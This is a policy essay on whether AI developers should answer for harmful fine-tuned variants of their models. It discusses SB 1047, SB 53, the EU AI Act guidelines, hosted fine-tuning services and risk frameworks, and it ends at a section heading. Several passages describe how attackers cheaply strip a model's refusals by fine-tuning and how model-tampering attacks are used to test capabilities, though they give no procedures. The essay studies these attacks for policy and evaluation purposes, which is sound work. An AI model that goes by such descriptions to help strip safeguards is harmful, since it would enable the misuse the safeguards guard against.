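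Foreseeing that attackers will fine-tune a model to do harm doesn't by itself give its developer a duty to prevent it. Courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from criminals, even when the crime is foreseeable. A knife maker can be certain that somebody will use one of its knives in a stabbing, but hardly anyone thinks it should stop selling knives. The duty also depends on how severe the harm would be, how much the product adds to what the criminal could do anyway, and how much the precautions would burden everyone else.

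Even if premise 2 were always true, line 4 wouldn't follow from line 3. Line 3 is about who answers for harm after it happens, while line 4 is about what an assessor should take into account beforehand. A bank buying a safe has reason to test how long a burglar would need to open it, even though any burglary would be the burglar's fault.

### An attacker strips refusals, an attacker adds a skill, and a customer does neither

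How well the argument works depends on how the variant came about. If an attacker only removes the refusals, they do so freely, deliberately and knowingly, so they are fully to blame for the harm. But the dangerous ability (K in the earlier notation) was already in the model, and the developer put it there, perhaps unintentionally. The developer should also have expected someone to remove the refusals, since researchers have often shown that fine-tuning does this.

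The developer's position is then a little like the decorator's, with the refusals as the lock. The comparison is imperfect because the decorator worked for the owner of the house, while the developer may have no relationship with the strangers a variant could hurt. Courts often look for such a relationship before they impose a duty, though a legislature can impose a duty without one.

An attacker who trains in a skill that the model lacked is closer to the man with the petrol. The added ability, G, is the dangerous part, and it is largely the attacker's own work. The developer still contributed the general competence that made the training possible, which is a small contribution if the attacker could have started from a dozen other models and a larger one if only this model was good enough to learn the skill. An added skill is also harder to foresee. OpenAI could assume that people would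 try to make gpt-oss better at hacking, but its own researchers gained very little when they tried.

The argument is weakest when the variant comes from an honest customer. A company might fine-tune a model on its own customer-service records and accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found that this can happen even with harmless training data. Premise 1 is then false, because the company never chose to make a harmful variant and probably doesn't know that it has one. One of the company's users may later freely choose to misuse the model, but by then the refusals have already been weakened by accident.

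Here the developer could have warned the customer, and a provider of hosted fine-tuning could have tested the variant. The customer should also have tested it before offering it to the public. They may all have failed in a duty to take precautions, even though none of them wanted any harm. A rule that excludes variants because attackers are to blame for them would not address this case.

### SB 1047 and other people's variants

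The March 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 counted any capability that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The June version instead divided responsibility by computing power. The developer of a "covered model", which took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies and copies that someone had fine-tuned using no more than 3×10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned with more than that became a new covered model.

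At that point, responsibility shifted to whoever had done the fine-tuning, as the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in June 2024. The committee backed the bill but doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to such a high threshold. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI had said its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated to be roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion tokens is more than 20 million times as much.

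Computing power is a poor measure of who made a model dangerous. Stripping refusals takes so little of it that the original developer always remains responsible. That is defensible, because the ability was already in the model. But a skilled team might also add a dangerous ability while staying well below the threshold, and the original developer would have had to answer for that too. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) advised that, under the July version, developers licensing their models to other companies would need to make sure those companies couldn't retrain them to have hazardous capabilities.

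In August, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face sent a letter objecting to the bill to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The three organizations accepted that safety is a shared responsibility but asked that each party's share depend on its ability to cause or reduce harm (Mozilla, 2024). They objected to having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, especially for derivatives. They wrote that the developer of a word processor can't give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

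The word processor comparison is persuasive mainly because a kidnapper can do almost as much with a pen. It is therefore an argument more about marginal risk than about free choice, and it doesn't apply to a model that gives an attacker an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. Mozilla and its co-signatories had a better point about testing. A developer can't test every variant, so no amount of care would let it meet a duty to give assurance about all of them.

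Other opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Many of the final amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions.

The most important amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. In the version the California Legislature passed at the end of August, harm counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model or derivative had caused or "materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere didn't count. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it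 had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of damages. Developers couldn't have avoided this by making users accept liability as a condition of access, because the bill would have voided such terms.

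In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the final version of the bill in detail. He argued that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe could already expect to lose a negligence suit, so the bill mainly added transparency, through published safety plans and test results. He also pointed out that the duty to shut down a model covered only copies under the developer's control. His defence answers the complaint that the bill blamed developers for whatever attackers did, since a careful developer wouldn't have been liable merely because an attacker succeeded. It doesn't settle what reasonable care means for variants the developer can't see.

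The final wording on fine-tuned derivatives was odd, and even careful readers disagreed about it. Mowshowitz took the original developer to be responsible for any variant whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech thought that fine-tuned derivatives had to use at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The text matches neither reading:

| Computing power used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
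|---|---|---|
| Up to 3×10^25 operations | Not a fine-tuned derivative | Derivative, covered by the original developer's duties |
| More than 3×10^25 operations | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | New covered model, covered by the fine-tuner's duties |

Read literally, the bill didn't count a variant as a fine-tuned derivative if someone had stripped its refusals for a few hundred dollars. The legislators can hardly have intended this. Developers would still have had to explain how their tests dealt with modifications after training, including fine-tuning, whatever it cost, and a court might have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm. But the bill didn't clearly make anyone responsible for cheaply stripped variants, which are the ones that most worry proponents of the worst-variant standard.

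Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ever interpreted the clause. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted severe consequences for "bad actors" but didn't mention derivatives or fine-tuning, so it is a mistake to cite the veto as a rejection of the idea that developers should answer for other people's variants.

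### Who has duties for a modified model now

The most explicit rule now in force is the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. These duties include documenting the model and having a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can enforce these duties with fines starting on 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

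Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

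A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the full duties to assess and reduce the risk of the new version.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This is close to the distinction between an attacker who strips refusals and one who trains in a new skill. It also suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though the Commission doesn't say this explicitly about malicious fine-tuning.

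Hardly any attacker will reach the threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training compute would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Removing the model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present.

The one-third figure is open to some argument. The guidelines treat it as only indicative, and a modification that uses little compute could in principle change systemic risk significantly. The European Commission FAQ presents the figure more like a fixed threshold, but neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

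In hosted fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training, it is also unclear which of them has modified the model. The European Commission wants to decide this case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which points towards the provider. The answer matters because the one-third rule doesn't apply to a provider's own changes. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model under the guidelines, and the original provider's duties continue.

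The guidelines also don't apply to EU liability law. They determine who must write documents and assess risks, but not who must compensate a victim.

California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a very high computing threshold. According to a summary by the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each model they release. Developers set their own standards, but they must explain whether and how they assess such risks.

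SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on derivatives. It counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold, but it doesn't assign responsibility for variants that other people make. Someone who removes a model's refusals on a rented computer uses far less computing than the threshold and has no duties under this law.

The original developer may still have to consider variants that attackers make. An earlier version of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would materially contribute to the harm, and the final law kept this approach. A developer that can foresee attackers removing the refusals from an open-weight model therefore has good reason to cover this in its framework, although the law doesn't require it to fine-tune the model to find out what would happen.

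The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 addressed the attacker's free choice more directly. It counted harm done by another person as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through reasonable changes to design, security or safety procedures. New York later reworked the act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the revised act takes effect in January 2027.

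The June 2025 conditions summarize well what survives the philosophical argument. The attacker's free choice protects the developer unless the misuse was likely and the developer could reasonably have done something about it. But these conditions would have been hard to apply to open weights. Someone will almost certainly strip a popular model's refusals, but it is much less certain that anyone will then use it to cause mass casualties. And if no available design could have kept the refusals in place, a court would have had to decide whether withholding the weights or filtering the training data was a reasonable alternative.

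### Whether safety belongs to the model

Newsom's complaint about context resembles an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made before the veto. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the two computer scientists, who had also worked on the marginal-risk framework, claim that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. They write that making a model that can't be misused is like "trying to make a computer that can't be ...".

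Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should sit outside the model, in places such as email filters. They give phishing as an example. A fraudulent email may look like any other email, with a deadline and a link, and only the page behind the link is malicious. The model never sees that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

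This objection to the worst-variant standard is strong for phishing. If the released model already writes convincing emails, an attacker has little reason to fine-tune it, and its worst variant won't be much more useful than the original. Refusals were never much protection against this kind of misuse.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees that many safety measures belong at the level of the product or the setting in which people use it, but he thinks some belong at the model level. He also thinks that finding the best place for each measure takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

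The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and O'Keefe accepts that context matters. They still disagree about how many exceptions there are, and here Narayanan and Kapoor seem to underrate the importance of a model's ability. Whether a capable model is dangerous depends on who uses it and what for, but a model that knows almost nothing about pathogens can't give much help with a biological weapon in any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the answer to whether a model can be misused is "always yes". That is true of misuse in general, but it doesn't account for the severity of the misuse, which a test of the worst variant partly measures.

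In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" because safety doesn't depend on the model alone. If it did, they argue, accountability would be fairly simple, since a company would be liable only when its safety guarantees failed. They think developers should morally bear some of the costs that misuse imposes on society, because they profit from beneficial uses, but they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

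As a first step, one proposal would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. It refers to the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For a hosted variant, that is often the provider. For downloaded weights, it may be the developer before release, and afterwards perhaps an email service or a company that sells synthetic DNA. A rule that relies on attackers to prevent the harm won't prevent much, even though they could do so at no cost.

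### When a test result can become evidence in court

Proponents of the standard can answer the whole objection by saying that assessing danger doesn't assign blame. An engineer who reports that a dam would fail in an earthquake isn't accusing its builders of causing earthquakes. Similarly, a high score for the worst variant means that an attacker could do a lot of harm with the model, whoever would be at fault. This is a convincing defence of measuring the score.

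The score of a model's worst variant is not an accusation against the developer, but that distinction matters less once a law refers to the measurement. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If a developer had found that its worst variant was highly dangerous, released the weights anyway and later ended up in court, a lawyer could have used the record as strong evidence that the developer had foreseen the harm.

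Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, even without any new law, a company has little interest in building the most powerful attack it can with its own model. If it succeeds and can't prevent the misuse, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing something people can use for attacks, so it is better off not finding out. They recommend that outside parties lead such tests. If companies can choose whether to run the tests themselves, making them liable for what they knew gives them another reason not to.

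Legislators can reduce this incentive by requiring the test and penalizing developers who skip it. SB 1047 partly did this, since a rigorous investigation would have counted in the developer's favour. If an attacker later produced a dangerous variant, a company that had tested carefully and found little danger before release would have been in a much better position than one that had never tested. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm from a variant however careful it was, so testing would not have been a defence.

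Reasonable care also doesn't require preventing the worst case at any cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a variant could cause $500 million of damage and a precaution costs $3 million. If the precaution lowers the chance of damage from 2% to 1%, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, and a developer who skips it is negligent. If it lowers the chance only from 2% to 1.8%, it prevents $1 million of expected harm, and skipping it is reasonable, even though the variant is just as dangerous.

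A law that used this test would need to consider the worst-variant score alongside the likelihood of an attack and the precautions available. It could then treat two developers with the same score differently if, for example, one had closely monitored every customer and the other had published the weights without testing them. A law that made developers liable whenever the score crossed a threshold would treat both the same. The proponents' answer would then no longer hold, because liability would depend on the assessment alone.

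## Does the standard penalize providers who offer customization?

Two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, sell access to the same closed model with the same refusals and filters, but only Birch also sells hosted fine-tuning. The model is Model X from the earlier example, which scores 5 as released and 70 once someone has removed its refusals, against a threshold of 60. Aster's customers can only use the released model, so Aster passes with a 5. Birch's customers can make variants, so Birch fails with a 70 unless its screening catches every harmful training job.

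The worst-variant standard scores a model together with the access that users have to it. Birch could object that it built nothing more dangerous than Aster did, but it gives its users more access, so its higher score reflects a real difference in what an attacker with an account could do. Similarly, a van hire company that lets customers remove the speed limiter runs a bigger risk than a competitor that has identical vans but doesn't allow this.

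The gap of 65 points probably exaggerates that difference. Aster's score of 5 is based on what testers could get the released model to do, and users may find prompts that the testers never tried. Birch's score of 70 doesn't account for its monitoring and bans, which would stop some customers before they got much use out of a harmful variant. Neither score reflects what happens to customers who need a custom model and can't get one from Aster.

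### What customers use fine-tuning for

Companies buy fine-tuning partly to save money. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for its cloud customers, lists four benefits: better results than prompting alone, training on more examples than fit in one request, shorter and therefore cheaper prompts, and faster answers. OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

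The most recent figures for specialist work come from advertising. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* quotes several customers who fine-tuned Microsoft's models. AT&T says its version beats OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of 5G networks and costs a fiftieth as much. Optimizely, which makes website-testing software, raised a model's score on its coding test from 66.1 to 83.6. Woven by Toyota, which develops car software, fine-tuned a model that produced a ready-to-use fix in 44% of the cases it examined where leading models' fixes had needed human rework.

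Microsoft presumably chose its happiest customers. The Toyota figure also covers only cases in which the other models had already failed, so it can't show which model is better overall. Optimizely's figure is the most informative of the three because it compares the same model before and after training. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes a broader claim in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). The 66% is presumably a relative gain, since a model that already gets half its answers right can't improve by 66 points.

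OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o came first on a test of writing database queries, with 71.8% against 70.4% for the runner-up. OpenAI didn't give GPT-4o's score without fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much the extra training helped.

Evidence for less-served languages is more limited. Microsoft AI quotes one customer who reports a significant improvement in recognizing what callers want across languages and dialects but gives no figure.

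Companies also want to train on data that they can't share freely. AWS promises that such data never leaves its own environment. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a service, still in private preview in June, that trains models inside a customer's "compliance boundary". A hosted service can meet many of these needs, but a hospital that isn't allowed to let records leave its own computers needs a copy of the weights.

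Researchers also use fine-tuning services, and safety researchers depend on them more than most. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary paid fine-tuning service to show that refusals were fragile, and Egler and colleagues made all 13 variants for their auditing study the same way. If providers end these services, outside researchers will need the provider's permission to repeat such experiments on closed models.

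### The case that withdrawal would raise total risk

Critics can argue that the standard is counterproductive as well as unfair. If a poor score harms Birch, it can improve the score immediately by closing its fine-tuning service. Some of its customers still need custom models, so they download an open-weight model and train that. Birch could inspect their data and switch off a bad variant on its own service, but nobody can do this on the customers' own machines. The total risk from all models may therefore go up even though Birch's score improves.

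Closing Birch's service would probably not make its attackers more dangerous, because it takes away their preferred option without adding a new one. Open-weight models were available to them all along, and an attacker who chose Birch anyway presumably expected to get further there, perhaps because its model was more capable.

Attackers can misjudge their chances, however. Suppose 20 of them use Birch, and its monitoring leaves each with only a 10% chance of success, so two are expected to succeed. With a weaker open-weight model that nobody monitors, each would have a 25% chance. If Birch were withdrawn and all 20 switched to the weaker model, expected successes would rise to five. If eight switched and the rest gave up, the number would stay at two, and if fewer than eight switched, it would fall. So withdrawal makes these attackers more dangerous only if many of them had underestimated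 Birch's monitoring and are persistent enough to start again with another model.

Honest customers who move to open-weight models may matter more. If a company accidentally weakens a model's refusals at Birch, Birch can test the variant and filter its answers. On its own computers, the same company may do neither, and a stranger could then misuse its product. The company might also publish the weights. Over time, customers who move bring money and engineers to open-weight models, which improves those models for everyone, including attackers. That effect could be large, but it would be very hard to trace to one provider's decision.

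Besides using Birch or their own machines, customers can use a fine-tuned open-weight model on another provider's servers, where that provider can still monitor it. In March 2026, for example, Amazon began hosting reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, according to *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Anyone could already download the weights and make the same variants, so hosting doesn't worsen an open-weight model's score, and the standard gives Amazon no reason to withdraw the service.

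The claim that withdrawal raises total risk is plausible but still a hypothesis. Testing it would require data on how many providers withdraw fine-tuning because of a poor score, where their customers go, how many of those customers cause harm on purpose or by accident, and how much of that harm the provider's controls had been preventing. Nobody appears to have measured any of these. Amazon's expansion shows that a large company expects demand for customized open-weight models, but it isn't evidence that people are leaving closed ones.

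### OpenAI closes its self-serve service

A large provider is now withdrawing fine-tuning, which might look like the incentive argument coming true. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would close its self-serve service in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
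| 23 October 2026 | Variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their variants |

OpenAI lets customers keep using existing variants until it retires the models they came from, but that can leave them little time. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January 2027 can use the result for little more than a week, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after that. One developer on the company's forum asks, in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on training a variant has been wasted.

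OpenAI gave a commercial and technical reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. It said prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Customers on the forum have guessed at other motives. One suggested in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the decision might be a way to save money, and another thought OpenAI was short of computing power.

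None of this mentions safety. OpenAI's general rules allow it to retire models early over safety concerns, but it hasn't said it used that exception here. Without better evidence, the closure doesn't support the claim that testing worst variants makes providers stop offering customization.

OpenAI's explanation is believable, though the company contributed to the fall in demand. The newest models in its shutdown schedule for fine-tuned versions date from April 2025. By 2026, a customer had to compare a fine-tuned version of an old model with an unmodified new one, and the new one would often be the better choice. The customers in Microsoft's advertisement, who could fine-tune newer models, report that fine-tuning is still worthwhile. Both accounts could be true of different customers. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who thinks that a small elite with its own specialists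 is training models more than ever, while everyone else now works on prompts, tools and tests around an unmodified model.

The closure could still help test the displacement argument, because thousands of organizations may have lost access on known dates. OpenAI can see which of them switched to its newer models and which stopped buying from it. Researchers could survey those that stopped to find out whether they moved to another host or to their own computers. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the closure from that of better models, since some customers would have given up fine-tuning anyway.

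### What other providers still offer

Customers who want hosted fine-tuning can still buy it from the three largest cloud companies. In May 2026, Microsoft listed most of the OpenAI models that OpenAI was withdrawing from fine-tuning, along with open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train Gemini models and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

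Some of these offers are also shrinking. Microsoft set 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 models, though it supports fine-tuned variants for some time after a model retires. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, the company also extended training on those two models in February 2026 for existing customers, hundreds of whom were using fine-tuned versions.

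Most of the closed models that anyone can fine-tune on these services are small or old, which could have many causes, including cost. The standard penalizes customization only for models capable enough that a fine-tuned variant could exceed the threshold, so Birch could let everybody fine-tune a weak model like Model Y and still pass. Claude 3 Haiku is very unlikely to be that capable, but the standard may well penalize a provider that wants to sell fine-tuning of its best model.

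### Testing closed models without their safeguards

Proponents can also deny that the standard treats Aster as leniently as the thought experiment suggests. A developer can remove the refusals from its own model in the laboratory, whether or not it lets customers do so, and leading developers have committed to doing something similar.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) called for tests that approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, using a version that rarely refuses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) told testers to assume that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, and to test models without any safety training that could hide their abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was less specific. It committed the company to giving models tools and other additions during tests, so that the results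 would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them.

If Aster follows a policy like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, it has to report that its model reaches 70 without refusals. This is stricter than the worst-variant standard, under which Aster could report a 5 because its customers can't fine-tune. Birch would report 70 plus whatever ability its customers could add through training, perhaps 73. The two companies' results are then nearly the same, and both have to show that their safeguards are strong enough for a dangerous model. Birch still has the harder job, because its other safeguards must work even after a customer has removed the refusals, but that seems fair given the extra access it sells.

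Fine-tuning tests may even show how well Aster's refusals would hold up against ordinary users. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues took models whose developers had tried to remove harmful abilities, and compared five attacks that used only prompts with six that changed the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning. The success rates of the attacks that changed the model helped to predict those of prompt attacks not used in making the prediction, and the estimates were usually too high rather than too low. So if testers can't bring out a dangerous ability even by changing the model, an unforeseen prompt is unlikely to do so.

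A fine-tuning test is useful because nobody can try every prompt. Finding nothing with a thousand prompts is weak evidence about the next one, whereas fine-tuning gives a rough upper limit on what prompts can elicit. That limit isn't guaranteed, because it rests on a pattern in the models and attacks that Che and colleagues tested. Leading closed models are much larger and have more layers of protection, so the pattern may not hold for them.

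A conservative estimate can also be far too high. If fine-tuning gets 70 points out of Aster's model and the best possible prompt gets only 20, the test greatly overstates how dangerous Aster's customers are. Aster still has good reason to run the test and to look harder at its safeguards when the score is high, but a high score doesn't justify treating Aster as though it had already given every customer the worst variant.

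### Limiting who may fine-tune

Birch can approve fine-tuning customers one by one instead of selling to everyone or closing the service. Microsoft does this with GPT-5 (Microsoft, 2026). It offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for that model, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and the training rewards the better ones. Microsoft gives no safety reason for either restriction, so this is evidence only that a provider can run such a system commercially. Microsoft AI also licenses the weights of some of its own models, at first only through projects with selected customers, who get a copy without the weights becoming public.

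Whether requiring approval improves Birch's score depends on which user the assessor has in mind. A novice with no company and a few thousand dollars won't be approved and can use only the released model, so the score falls back to 5. A well-funded group with a convincing front company may be approved, so the score stays at 70. An assessor should therefore report a result for each kind of user. Under a single score for "hosted fine-tuning", Birch would get no credit for vetting customers and could pass only by withdrawing the service.

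Suppose 1,000 honest customers and ten attackers want to fine-tune Birch's model, and the approval process rejects 200 of the customers and nine of the attackers. Birch then serves 800 honest customers and one attacker, all of whom it would exclude by closing the service. Keeping the service open is probably a good choice if the attacker wants to write scam emails, since Birch's monitoring may catch the misuse and the damage is limited. It may be a terrible choice if a few sessions with the variant would help someone build a biological weapon.

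The 200 rejected customers are unlikely to be a random sample. A graduate student or a group of volunteers working on a minority language often lacks the lawyers, billing history and contact at the provider that a large company has, though they may benefit more from customization. OpenAI's closure, whatever its motive, had the same bias, because it cut off newcomers first and regular customers last. A provider could reduce this bias by accepting other evidence of good faith, such as a reference from a university, or by offering weaker models without requiring approval.

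Providers can also prepare a less restricted variant themselves and give it only to people they have vetted. A security company may need a model that will write a working attack so it can test its own systems, and if the provider makes that variant, the company doesn't have to remove refusals itself. Hong and colleagues' trial depended on a similar arrangement, in which providers switched off their safety classifiers. OpenAI seems to vary access to its cybersecurity models by customer, since it advises users of GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview, which it plans to retire in February 2027, to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

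A variant like this would get a very bad score by design. If assessors judged the provider's whole service by it, the provider would have a strong reason to cancel the program, and the security company might turn to an uncensored open-weight model instead. It makes more sense to apply the score only to the people who have access to the variant, and then assess how well the provider keeps everyone else out. Anthropic was slow to discover that a few contractors had gained access to a model without its biology filters, which suggests that such restrictions need checking.

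## Assessing several variants instead of only the worst

An accounting firm might fine-tune a model on its own invoices while a criminal group fine-tunes the same model to write malware. An assessor using the worst-variant standard considers only the criminals' variant. Under the main alternative, the assessor describes the range of variants that different users could make, from the unmodified model to the worst one, and weighs each by who could make it and what would stop them.

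The assessor still estimates D(v), the dangerous capability of each variant, but also gives each one a weight, w(v), equal to the share of people intent on harm who would end up using it. A variant that a hobbyist can build and upload gets much more weight than one that only a government could build and would keep private.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The fullest version of this idea comes from Tse and colleagues, who tell developers of open-weight models to think before release about a "distribution of possible downstream model variants". The word "distribution" suggests numbers, but the framework contains no probabilities and no formula for combining them. It asks for an overall judgment along four dimensions:

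- The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including the rules they work under and whether anyone oversees them.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This may be an attacker, but it may also be a flaw in the model or a mistake by an honest user.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes a particular harm possible, especially one whose absence would stop an attacker.
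- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies check orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat sources and the capability together create more exposure than society can absorb. Whether the same weights are acceptable could therefore change from year to year as defences improve or weaken. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", which is awkward to apply to open weights because people in every country can download them on the same day. A careful assessor would probably have to use the resilience of a poorly defended country.

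Tse and colleagues also divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four classes. The last column of this table is an inference from their descriptions:

| Class | Means | Variants within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Don't change weights, and rely on tools that others have published | The released model and anything that somebody has uploaded |
| Skilled developers | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | Stripped versions of small and medium-sized models |
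| Professional teams | Enough engineers to retrain a whole model and build software around it | Stripped versions of the largest models, perhaps with some added skill |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Nearly anything the developer could have made |

A variant's weight in the assessment depends less on how many people could make it than on whether any of them would share it, because ordinary users can run whatever a professional team uploads.

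The framework also covers unintended harm, which the worst-variant standard mostly misses. When a flaw turns up in an open-weight model that many products use, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A customer-service assistant that has accidentally lost some of its refusals will never be the worst variant, but there may be thousands of such assistants.

### What the framework keeps of the worst case

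For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the enabling capability by what a well-resourced actor could get by fine-tuning the weights. So the framework still requires a worst-case test, alongside other considerations. Developers of closed models can instead measure the system as they intend to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place.

Assessing only the variants that the provider intends to run is reasonable for a hosted model that customers can't change. It is too lenient if the provider sells fine-tuning, because it leaves out harmful variants that the provider didn't intend to run. In that case, an assessor should include the variants that customers could make and test them with the provider's controls switched on.

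The framework applies its lower threshold for open-weight models to the capability of the model as released, which mostly avoids counting the loss of refusals twice. An assessor who has already measured the worst variant should compare that variant's capability with the ordinary threshold.

After weighing all this, the developer puts the model in one of three zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model after ordinary safety work, with documentation and some monitoring. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only with further precautions, such as releasing it in stages, restricting it to approved users, or keeping it on the developer's own servers while deciding whether to publish the weights. A model enters the red zone if it crosses a limit set for a field such as biology or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends its release.

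The green zone requires the remaining risk to be broadly acceptable for modified versions of the model too, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. For a full open release, this comes very close to using the worst-variant standard as a release rule. The main difference is that the framework is based on risk, which also depends on the number of likely attackers and the strength of society's defences, while the standard is based only on capability.

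The yellow zone is difficult for open-weight developers because most of the precautions that make a yellow-zone model tolerable stop working once the weights are public. A developer can restrict access while the weights are private, but before publishing them it needs a reason to think the model now belongs in the green zone.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

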